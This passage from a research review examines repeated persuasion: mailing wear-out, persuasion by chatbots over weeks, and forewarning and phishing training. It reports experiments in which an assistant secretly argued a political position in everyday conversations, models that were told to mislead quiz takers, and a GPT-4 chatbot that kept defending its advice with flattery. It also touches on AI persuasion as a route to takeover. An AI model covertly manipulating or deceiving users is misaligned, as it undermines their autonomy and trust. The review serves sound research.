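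Allcott and Rogers conclude that a sender should start with frequent messages and then send fewer once people have formed habits. They estimate that this could be more than three times as cost-effective as sending a single report. The advice is more useful for goals like saving energy, where people have to keep doing something, than for a petition, which needs only one signature from each person.

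Voting reminders are closer to that case. In *How Much GOTV Mail is Too Much?* (GOTV stands for "get out the vote"), Green and Zelizer (2017) studied the 2014 Senate election in New Hampshire, where a conservative group sent registered Republican women up to ten mailings encouraging them to vote. The mail raised turnout, but mailings beyond the fifth brought no further gain. The extra mailings didn't noticeably discourage people from voting, so their main downside was the cost of sending them.

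*Getting the Message Out*, a review of such campaigns, cites an average turnout gain of only 0.16 percentage points per mailing. Five mailings that each had that effect would add 80 voters for every 10,000 people. Mailings that apply social pressure, by telling people that researchers are checking whether they vote, raise turnout by an average of 2.85 points. That is about as much as 18 ordinary mailings would if their effects added up, though the New Hampshire result suggests they wouldn't. When repeat mailings add less and less, campaigns may therefore do better to change the message than to send it again.

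Fundraisers worry about annoying people because they want to ask the same donors again next year. *The Hidden Costs of Nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2018) found that a charity's reminders increased donations but also made many more people unsubscribe from its mailing list. In *Does Irritation Induced by Charitable Direct Mailings Reduce Donations?*, Van Diepen, Donkers and Franses (2009) ran a field experiment with large Dutch charities and found that extra mailings irritated donors, but the irritation didn't reduce what they gave. One difference is that an email usually has an unsubscribe link, so an annoyed reader can end all future appeals with one click.

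The clothing catalogues described earlier also had shrinking returns. Sending 42% more of them raised purchases by only 5% among frequent customers and 14% among other customers, so purchases per catalogue fell by about 26% and 20%.

### The rate per message and the total

A sender can misjudge the effect of repeating a message by looking only at the response to each message or only at the total response. Suppose a charity randomly divides 60,000 supporters into six equal groups. Over a year, it sends each group a different number of emails asking for a small gift. People can give more than once, and some give without any email.

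| Emails in the year | Gifts from 10,000 people | Gifts caused by the emails | Gifts caused per email | Gain from each additional email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 460 | 360 | 180 | 160 |
| 4 | 700 | 600 | 150 | 120 |
| 8 | 900 | 800 | 100 | 50 |
| 12 | 880 | 780 | 65 | −5 |

When the charity sends eight emails a year instead of one, the gifts caused per email fall from 2% of recipients to 1%, but the total caused over the year quadruples. If the charity judged its campaign by the rate per email rather than the year's total, it would send one email instead of eight and lose 600 gifts.

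The charity should decide when to stop by looking at the last column, which falls faster than the average. The eight-email group averages 100 gifts per email, but that includes the productive early emails, and the last four add only 50 gifts each. Suppose that each email also makes 100 people unsubscribe, and that the emails would otherwise have led each of them to make an average of 0.6 extra gifts in later years. The charity then loses 60 future gifts with every email. The third and fourth emails are worth sending, but the fifth to eighth aren't, even though they raise this year's total.

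As with the monthly petition emails, the falling rate doesn't show that people are becoming less willing to donate. Someone who donated in January may ignore the February email because they have just given.

Small rates also add up for recipients, which matters most for fraud. If a person has a 1% chance of falling for each of 50 fraudulent messages in a year, and the chances are independent, the risk of falling for at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If experience halved the chance for each message, the yearly risk would drop to 22%. But if fraudsters also used AI to send twice as many messages, the risk would return to 39%, so people can get better at resisting each message and still be no safer over the year.

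### Does varied wording delay wear-out?

Language models can reword an appeal for every mailing at almost no cost, so a sender never has to use the same text twice. If people mainly get bored with the wording, this could delay wear-out for a long time. Rewording would help much less if they are tired of the topic or the request.

Long before language models existed, some advertising experiments compared cosmetic changes to a message, such as a new layout, with changes to its arguments. Cosmetic changes worked better on people who had little reason to think about the product, and new arguments worked better on people who did. This fits the results on exams and acid rain, where people who cared paid closer attention to the content. It suggests that a language model that only paraphrases would do little to hold an interested audience's attention.

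The home energy reports contained new tips each time, which may be one reason they kept working for years. But no group received the same report every time, so the trials can't show how much the variety contributed. The immediate response also fell sharply after the fourth report, despite the new tips.

Research on illusory truth suggests that a sender might be able to vary the text of a message without losing the benefit of familiarity. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, statements repeated in different words gained about as much credibility as statements repeated word for word, although only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording. Varying the text could also hide the repetition and make people less likely to notice that someone is trying to persuade them, which would help dishonest senders at least as much as honest ones.

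None of these experiments tested whether AI-written variations of a message delay wear-out. A charity could test this by sending one group the same email six times, a second group six versions of it written by a language model, and a third group six emails that each make a new argument.

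## What happens when people use a persuasive chatbot for weeks?

Someone who uses the same assistant every day gives it many chances to repeat an argument, in new words each time and during conversations about other topics. The company that runs the assistant could make it do this by changing its hidden instructions. People worry about this because of episodes like the one in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tested a much subtler version in their field experiment on universal basic income. Eight weeks of covert arguments changed attitudes about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation.

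### An assistant with a hidden goal

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, so that people could use it in place of ChatGPT or Claude. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another AI system could import their preferences from it. For four weeks, participants got used to the assistant through paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

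The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of basic income.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly challenged their view.

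The secret instructions told the assistant to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, then add a sentence or two for or against basic income. It could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if the subject didn't fit. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into everyday talk about work and money. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

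| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Typical length of the sentences that named basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so unequal dropout is unlikely to explain the results. The covert effect is only barely statistically significant, and even that depends partly on the researchers' plan to test for movement in only one direction.

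The effect of the arguments showed no sign of building up over time. In seven weekly surveys, the estimated effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD and never differed significantly from zero. These surveys were less precise than the final survey because they asked only one of its three questions. Most people in the covert group also hadn't yet heard anything about basic income when they answered the early surveys, so little effect could have accumulated by then.

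### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a two-step process in which people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Chen and colleagues apply this to chatbots and object that most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to receive the message. The covert assistant had trouble getting people to receive its messages and to accept them.

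The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken 11 more weeks. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to hear about basic income at least once.

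Some mentions didn't argue for the side the chatbot was instructed to support. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for that side by 51 percentage points. As calculated earlier, the effect among those reached is therefore about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

If the covert assistant had fallen short only because many people never heard an argument, it would have moved attitudes by 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. The tenfold gap between the two methods is therefore a factor of about two, because many people heard no arguments, multiplied by a factor of about five, because the effect was weaker on those who did. The weaker effect explains most of the gap, but the calculation counts a person as reached after a single aside, and people who heard any arguments heard fewer than three on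 average in eight weeks.

An aside probably persuades less than a long conversation. A sentence or two has room for perhaps one claim, and in the earlier experiments the conversations with the most claims were the most persuasive. A user who asked for help with a household budget also has no reason to reply to a remark about basic income, so any objection goes unstated and the assistant can't answer it.

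The covert group's effect may also have faded before it was measured. People in the open conversation gave their opinions straight afterwards, while someone in the covert group might have read an argument in August and answered the survey at the end of September. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation in which the subject could be raised within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them, the effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure but two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is exploratory because being in that group depended on how people used the assistant.

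Weak models are an unlikely explanation. Before the launch, the researchers tested both of the assistant's models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, in single conversations about basic income with other participants, and the models moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. Secrecy didn't rule out persuasion either, because the assistant also hid its goal in the side experiment on social media and still changed attitudes, though nine weeks later the effect was too small to detect. The covert assistant lacked a conversation that was actually about basic income.

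### Did more exposure help?

Velez and colleagues also checked whether people changed their minds more when their conversations gave the assistant more chances to raise the subject. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks through the covert version of the assistant to predict how many chances it would have. The third of people with the most predicted chances later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the attitudes of the first group changed no more than those of the second.

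This is weaker evidence against an effect of repetition than it seems. If each persuasive conversation added the same small amount, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the second, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference that small. People who often talk about money and work may also be harder to persuade about basic income because they already know more about it.

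Another comparison suggests that exposure matters. It was easier for the models to work in a case for basic income than a case against it, so opponents of basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned the subject, while supporters had 1.8. The assistant moved opponents by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022. Opponents weren't simply easier to persuade, because in the open conversation supporters moved more, by 0.42 SD against 0.22. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and both covert estimates are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

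### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to say that their assistant seemed biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). All four differences were only just significant after correction for multiple testing.

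These participants' behaviour didn't change detectably. They trusted the assistant about as much as other participants did, and sent about as many messages. However, they were paid $4 a week to use it, and unpaid customers might have stopped. They also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly. Its chatbot would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder to have a larger effect, and users would notice. They tested this indirectly by generating subtle and more forceful replies to 437 real messages and scoring them with a reward model, an AI model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The subtle replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

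But noticing an attempt at persuasion doesn't necessarily protect people from it. Participants rated the open conversation as far more biased than a neutral chat (by 1.28 SD), yet it changed their attitudes ten times as much as the covert arguments did. If customers notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, the company may lose some of them but still influence those who stay.

Independent auditors may be better placed than users to catch covert persuasion. They could ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers, since any attempt to persuade has to appear in the text. A company that wanted to move its users politically left or right in general would have to alter answers on many subjects, which would make the change easier to find.

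### Why the result could be too high or too low

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Attitudes to basic income are unusually easy to change, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. The payments and the added news story also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

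Other features of the study limited how persuasive the assistant could be. The researchers changed only its instructions, which they deliberately kept restrained. They didn't train the models to persuade, although such training had raised persuasiveness in earlier experiments. A company could also steer what the assistant finds when it searches the web. Participants had only four weeks to get to know the assistant, while many people might use one for years.

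The experiment doesn't show how long either effect lasts. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

### Weekly conversations in Italy

The Talk2AI project (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) gave people much more exposure to a subject than the covert assistant did. In the spring of 2025, 770 Italian adults each had one conversation a week for four weeks, or 3,080 in total. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four language models and one of three subjects: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. Each person kept the same model and subject throughout.

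In each session, the person wrote at least 50 words about their position and then exchanged ten messages with the model. The researchers used hidden text to instruct the models to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject. They didn't tell the models to win people over to a particular view. The website also encouraged people to push back, with suggested replies that asked for more detail or disputed what the model had written.

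After each conversation, people rated how strongly they still held their initial view and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how human the model seemed and divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

Carrillo and colleagues found that conviction was the most stable of the four measures. People who began highly convinced rarely became much less so, and ratings on all four typically moved by only about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next. Reported opinion change varied more, and many people rated it moderately high. The researchers interpret those ratings as a feeling of having been influenced, which can come and go while the underlying view stays the same.

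Everyone had the same four sessions, so the study can't isolate an effect of repetition. No comparison group had just one conversation or talked about something unrelated. Participants' conviction stayed stable, but that doesn't show that the conversations had no effect, because opinions might have drifted without them.

Another problem is that people gave their first conviction rating after their first conversation. If that conversation had weakened their views and the next three had done nothing, the ratings would look just as stable. Finally, 2,644 people registered but only 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 passed the quality checks. People who found the conversations irritating or unsettling may have been among those who left.

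### Five days of personal advice

As people get used to an assistant, they may become more willing to take its advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the model was given no information about the person, another got summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third got a profile based on a long survey the person had filled in beforehand.

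Day by day, people in all three groups became more inclined to accept and act on the model's advice. They also felt closer to the model, told it more about themselves, and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation made little difference to most of these trends.

After the first conversation, people with either personalised model were less inclined to take its advice than people whose model was not personalised, by 0.34 to 0.39 points on the rating scale. Ratings then rose by about 0.08 points a day in the group without personalisation and 0.13 in the group with survey profiles. At those rates, the gap between these two groups would have shrunk by about half by the fifth day.

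Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have disliked a model that seemed to know about them before they were familiar with it. That explanation doesn't fit the version with summaries, which had no earlier conversation to draw on during the first day. Both personalised versions had the same instructions on how to use personal information, and the way those instructions changed the model's writing seems a likelier cause.

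The experiment is a sound test of personalisation because it assigned people to versions at random, but its evidence about repetition has the same weakness as Talk2AI's. Everyone had five conversations, each day had its own topic, and the results cover only people who finished all five days. Those who didn't want more advice could leave, and about 10% did.

The study also relied on people's own reports of whether they took the model's advice. In a task after the last conversation, the model suggested unusual uses for a household object. People who had talked to a personalised model were no more likely than others to accept impossible suggestions. Those whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory.

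If trust grows with use, a familiar assistant might persuade people more than an unfamiliar one would. In the basic income experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment didn't test how persuasive a trusted assistant could be if it argued openly and at length, because the open conversation was with a separate chatbot inside the survey.

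### How often do people talk politics with a chatbot?

A chatbot is most likely to persuade people about politics when they raise the subject themselves, which they seldom do. Velez and colleagues measured how often various subjects came up on their platform, and cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026.

| Subject | Where | Share of conversations |
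|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Experimental assistant | 0.04% |
| Immigration | Experimental assistant | 0.3% |
| The war in Iran | Experimental assistant | 0.7% |
| The 2026 midterm elections | Experimental assistant | 0.7% |
| Economic problems | Experimental assistant | 1.8% |
| Everyday money and work | Experimental assistant | 4.5% |
| Requests for advice on how to vote | Claude | 0.01% |
| Elections or voting | Claude | 0.51% |
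| Politics, policy or social issues of any kind | Claude | 5.75% |

Participants had 1,501 conversations about the midterms on the experimental platform in eight weeks, or roughly one for every two people. Interest may have grown in October and early November, after the experiment ended. Even so, the experiments described earlier gave everyone a political conversation that many people might not have in months of ordinary use.

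If Americans had 100 million chatbot conversations a day and only 0.01% were requests for voting advice, that would still be 10,000 requests a day. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change. That seems right for people who want to argue about immigration, but less so for people who ask how to vote on an obscure ballot measure.

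### Do experimental effects carry over to ordinary life?

In Chen and colleagues' two-step framework, a less persuasive message can have more influence if it reaches more people. Suppose a campaign's chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points among people who talk to it, but only 1% of voters do. Support in the whole electorate rises by 0.1 points. An advertisement that reaches 60% of voters and raises support by half a point among those who see it adds 0.3 points.

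In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the chatbot had no advantage in the second step. The teacher's video about college tuition still matched the chatbot five weeks later. But campaigns rarely get three minutes of anyone's time, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 5,267 people and real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements about immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advertisements and the chatbot produced almost identical shares of supporters, and the advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale.

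These chatbots were probably weaker than current ones. The researchers based the chatbots' instructions on door-to-door canvassing, with sympathetic listening and simple language. A chatbot typically wrote about 280 words in a whole conversation, while the AI systems that beat champion debaters wrote slightly more in a single message. A chatbot that gave people more facts might well have beaten the advertisements, but people would still have had to talk to it.

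Simon expects that the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit both helpful and harmful AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. For example, a chatbot that is good at persuading people to quit smoking can't help smokers who never open it.

Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) goes further and argues that success in experiments hasn't translated into persuasion in the real world. Tadepalli accepts the experimental results, including those in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reported the first version of the contest with debaters and canvassers. But every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models. Tadepalli argues that if the models were superhuman persuaders, the effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. The covert experiment, published a week later,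 supports this view for one kind of persuasion.

One reply is that moderate effects would be hard to see. If 5% of voters had a conversation that moved them 10 percentage points towards a candidate, the candidate's overall share would rise by half a point, far less than the margin of error of an ordinary opinion poll. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect such a change reliably, and an election has no control group. The lack of visible effects is therefore strong evidence that AI systems don't sway whole electorates, but only weak evidence that they couldn't tip a close race.

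*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, also concludes that AI systems probably don't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch is less confident than Tadepalli, and thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers worked on several of the largest experiments, also describes the real-world effects as uncertain.

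Tadepalli's claim is also too broad if it covers shopping. In the field trials described earlier, visitors to online shops, who weren't paid to take part, spent 10% to 16% more when a sales chatbot was available. Some of the increase came from useful answers rather than persuasion, but the chatbots still changed what people did. Shoppers have a reason to ask a shop's chatbot about a product, while few people have a similar reason to ask any chatbot about basic income. The results on covert political arguments may therefore be weak evidence about commercial advice.

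Exposure could also grow. Both Chen and Velez and their colleagues expect more opportunities for persuasion as people use chatbots for more of their lives. A company could speed this up by having its assistant start conversations about the news, much as the researchers did with suggested topics. Those suggestions almost doubled the share of people who heard about basic income, but they didn't lead to long discussions of it.

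In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI systems could soon exceed the best human persuaders, and that this ability would contribute to many of the most likely ways for AI to take control from people. Linch's definition of persuasion includes capturing attention and building relationships as well as changing beliefs in conversation. On that definition, getting attention is another skill that AI systems might become good at, whereas Simon treats the difficulty of getting it as a limit on what persuasion can achieve.

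Current experiments can't settle this because they either pay people for their attention or, like the covert assistant, do little to win it. The closest test so far comes from the companion apps that delayed users' goodbyes. Their best tactic kept people for about 80 seconds longer, which is far short of getting someone uninterested in politics to discuss it for 15 minutes.

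## Do people learn to resist?

People learn to discount an AI system that misleads them, but in experiments they learn quickly only when someone shows them the right answers. A short warning before people talk to a chatbot can roughly halve how much their political views change, at least for the next few minutes. Training has had much less effect on how often staff click links in the simulated phishing emails that employers send to test them.

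### Ten questions with the same persuader

The quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* gave each person with a chat partner ten chances to accept or reject that partner's advice. The researchers recruited 1,242 people online and randomly chose 888 of them to take the quiz, which had two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 354 chatted with another participant.

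For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

Participants complied with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Both rates overstate the persuaders' influence. People who worked alone got 70.2% of answers right, so when a persuader argued for the right answer, most people would have chosen it anyway.

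| Advice | Compliance rate | Accuracy | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, for the right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 pp |
| Human, for the right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 pp |
| Claude, for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 pp |
| Human, for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 pp |

People followed Claude's right advice almost twice as often as its wrong advice, but the wrong advice changed slightly more answers because people would have got about 70% of the answers right on their own. Right advice could correct only the other 30%. The persuasion rate adjusts for this by dividing the share of answers that changed by the share that could have changed. It was about 41% for right advice (12.2 / 29.8) and 22% for wrong advice (15.1 / 70.2).

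However, the figures for right advice don't quite match. There were only two possible answers, so following right advice meant answering correctly. Compliance and accuracy should therefore be equal, but compliance was 88.6% and accuracy was 82.4%. Using the compliance rates instead, right advice moved answers by 18.4 points and wrong advice by 15.9, so it is unclear which kind changed more answers. The persuasion rate is higher for right advice in both calculations.

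### Why did compliance with the AI fall?

On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with human persuaders. Compliance with Claude then fell by about one point per question, and its lead was about 4 points by the tenth. Compliance with human persuaders stayed level, so people weren't simply getting tired of the quiz. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, compliance fell by 0.8 points per question.

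One explanation is that people noticed the AI was unreliable. Compliance with Claude's wrong advice fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points over the whole quiz, while compliance with its right advice fell by only 0.45 points per question, which could be chance. Some people also had the experience of Claude arguing for a wrong answer while they remained at least 80% sure of the right one. Compliance was 72.6% before this experience and 60.5% after it. With human persuaders, the rates were 60.0% before and 59.1% after. If the gap with Claude arose only because people who know a lot have this experience more often and may comply less anyway, there should have been a similar gap with human persuaders.

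The AI's repetitive style is another possible cause. Repeated words are probably not the reason, because the share of words that a persuader had already used grew faster for humans than for either AI model. But when a newer Claude model counted repeated rhetorical patterns, it found an average of 5.3 per conversation for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for human persuaders. People may come to recognise such patterns as a sales technique. If that were the main cause, though, compliance with correct advice should have fallen more than it did.

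The researchers did not plan to analyze question order, so the pattern they found could be due to chance. The similar result with DeepSeek makes this less likely. The cause is still unclear, because nobody randomly varied how reliable or repetitive the AI was.

### Learning from the right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments from 2026 that varied an adviser's reliability. People answered 30 questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with the adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the participants were students and the adviser was an AI model. During the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth discussion, it always argued against the person's answer.

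The table shows how many people the AI won over in that last discussion.

| Experiment | Did people see the right answers? | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

The rates are lower in the third experiment because the last question was one the person had answered correctly and with great confidence, whereas in the first two it was one they were unsure about.

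When people weren't given the right answers, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them about as well as one that had been right four times. In the second experiment, people rated the always-wrong AI as more often incorrect than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they took its advice just as readily.

Seeing the right answers helped a lot, but in the first experiment the AI that had always been wrong still persuaded 61% of people to switch, when about 40% would have switched by chance. People also couldn't tell that the AI had been instructed to mislead them. They thought it was about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes.

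These results can be reconciled with the quiz, where people apparently learned from what they noticed themselves, because the learning in the quiz was slow. A fall of 1.6 points per question adds up to only about 6 points over four questions, and the second experiment compared groups of 50 and 35 people, which is too few to detect such a small difference. Both studies are compatible with people learning slowly from their own knowledge and quickly from the right answers. The third experiment gives good evidence that people learn quickly from the right answers, because it assigned people at random to see them or not.

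In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online had discussions with either GPT-5 or another participant and were given the right answers after each one. In the first discussion, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. By the last, it persuaded 90% if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. As in the quiz, people adjusted to an AI's record much more than to a person's. The researchers suggest that people expect an AI to behave more consistently, so they treat its record as a better guide to its next answer. Human advisers may also have earned less credit for being right because they couldn't explain why their answers were correct.

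In everyday use, people often ask a chatbot about things they can't check, or can check only months later. Questioning the chatbot isn't a reliable substitute for checking. Across the four experiments, models defending a wrong answer gave it up in 11% of the conversations where the person disagreed at the start. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then removed some questions on which the wrong answer was hardest to defend.

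Those models had instructions to persuade, but a chatbot can also keep defending its answer when challenged during ordinary work. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a business case. When they questioned its recommendation, it produced more supporting figures, then apologies and flattery, and then a wider mix of arguments, usually without changing its conclusion.

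### Persuasion knowledge, forewarning and inoculation

People's persuasion knowledge grows with experience. The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright developed this idea in 1994, arguing that a tactic loses some of its force once people recognise it as a tactic. A shopper who has often heard that an offer ends tonight may stop hurrying. This knowledge can carry over to a new seller, unlike the quiz takers' discovery that one partner was unreliable.

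A forewarning gives people some of this knowledge just before a message arrives. They learn that someone wants to persuade them, and sometimes also which side the person will argue for, which gives them time to think of objections. Inoculation also lets people practise. They see a weakened version of a misleading argument or tactic and learn what is wrong with it. Some online games do this by teaching players to recognise the techniques of fake news.

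All these methods depend on people using what they know at the right moment. In the experiment on covert arguments for and against basic income, some users sensed that their assistant was biased but kept using it.

### A warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested forewarning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 tried to change people's views on housing policy with either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 did the same on one of 15 political topics. Before the conversation, some people read a few sentences explaining that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate.

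The warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale (0.7 to 3.4). The two figures give different impressions because people's attitudes moved much further on some topics than on others.

The 48% is also a share of the total change between two ratings, and some of that change might have happened without persuasion. Because the AI usually argued against people's initial views, some people whose first ratings were extreme would have moved in its direction anyway. If people move 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, and 2 points of each change would have happened regardless, the warning has halved the total change but cut persuasion by two thirds, from 6 points to 2.

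In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. The conversation started right after the warning, so people had little time to prepare objections. Advance notice might help more if it came a day earlier.

These warnings worked better than AI labels usually do, perhaps because people can't learn the motive behind a message from an AI label. The warning and "Sponsored" label in the book-shopping experiment had no clear effect, but people choosing a book may care less about motives than people defending a political opinion.

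### Fifteen minutes as a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson. Participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, copied good answers and chose between responses to earn a higher score. Some tasks showed them manipulative text or had them produce persuasive messages, so the lesson was partly inoculation. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

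Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means, and the third recommended certain hotels. People who had taken the lesson had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. The dishonest chatbot got money from 32.4% of the control group, and 42% lower odds would reduce that rate to about 22%.

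The evidence is fairly weak. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 4% to 65%, and participants knew the money was imaginary. People who had taken the lesson scored higher on a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI, but those scores didn't predict who resisted the chatbots. The lesson may therefore have worked in some way the questionnaire didn't measure, such as by making people think about persuasion.

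Neither this study nor the one on warnings followed people up later, so they show only that protection can last for one conversation. Research on security training suggests how quickly such lessons fade. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reviews experiments in which people did better on security quizzes right after training but had lost the improvement four to five months later. In another experiment, the improvement was gone after one month.

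A company could repeat a warning before every conversation, but people tend to stop noticing warnings they see all the time. To find out how fast this happens, researchers could show people a warning daily for a month and then test whether it still helps them resist a persuasive chatbot.

### Is good advice resisted too?

A warning that makes people ignore everything a chatbot writes protects them from bad advice but also keeps them from benefiting from good advice. Based on the quiz results, an AI with the same effects as Claude that gave right advice on 90% of questions would raise people's accuracy from 70.2% to about 79.7%. A warning that halved the effect of all its advice would reduce their accuracy to about 74.9%. If only half of the advice were right, the AI would lower accuracy to about 68.8%, and the same warning would bring it back up to 69.5%. With these effects, a warning that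 weakens all advice equally helps only when less than about 55% of the advice is right.

Ideally, people would resist bad advice and still accept good advice. The quiz takers came closest to this, since their compliance fell mainly when the AI was wrong. But after GPT-5 had been right in only half of the earlier discussions, far fewer people accepted its last piece of advice, even though that advice was right for about half of them.

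The political warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which the researchers take as a sign that the protection was specific to persuasion. But people can report the same trust in AI as before and still reject its next useful suggestion. Neither experiment tested the warnings on beneficial advice, such as correct information about a vaccine.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, people who had taken the lesson were less likely to comply with each of the three chatbots, including the one that raised money for children. Among those who gave, trained people gave more to the charity than untrained people ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the dishonest chatbot ($43.18 against $60.82). The researchers see this as a hint that people had become more discerning, but the evidence is weak because it compares small groups of people who had already decided to give, and the money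 was imaginary.

### Months of simulated phishing

Employers have tested the same people with simulated phishing emails for much longer than anyone has with persuasive chatbots. Clicking on one of these emails often opens a web page with advice on how to spot the next one.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) analysed phishing tests at a large company with businesses in logistics, finance and transport. Ho and colleagues did the same at UC San Diego Health, a Californian healthcare organisation. Both employers randomly chose which staff would see training after clicking.

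| | Large company, 2019–2020 | Healthcare organisation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Duration | 15 months | 8 months |
| Test emails per person | 8 | 8 |
| Clicks per email sent | 5.7% | about 12.7% |
| People who clicked at least once | 32.1% | 56% |
| Difference in click rate with training | +0.9 pp | −1.7 pp |

At the company, people in the training group clicked on about 6.1% of the emails, compared with 5.2% in the group without training. One possible reason is that the training page made people feel protected. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. However, only 151 people completed the survey, and not all of them had seen the page.

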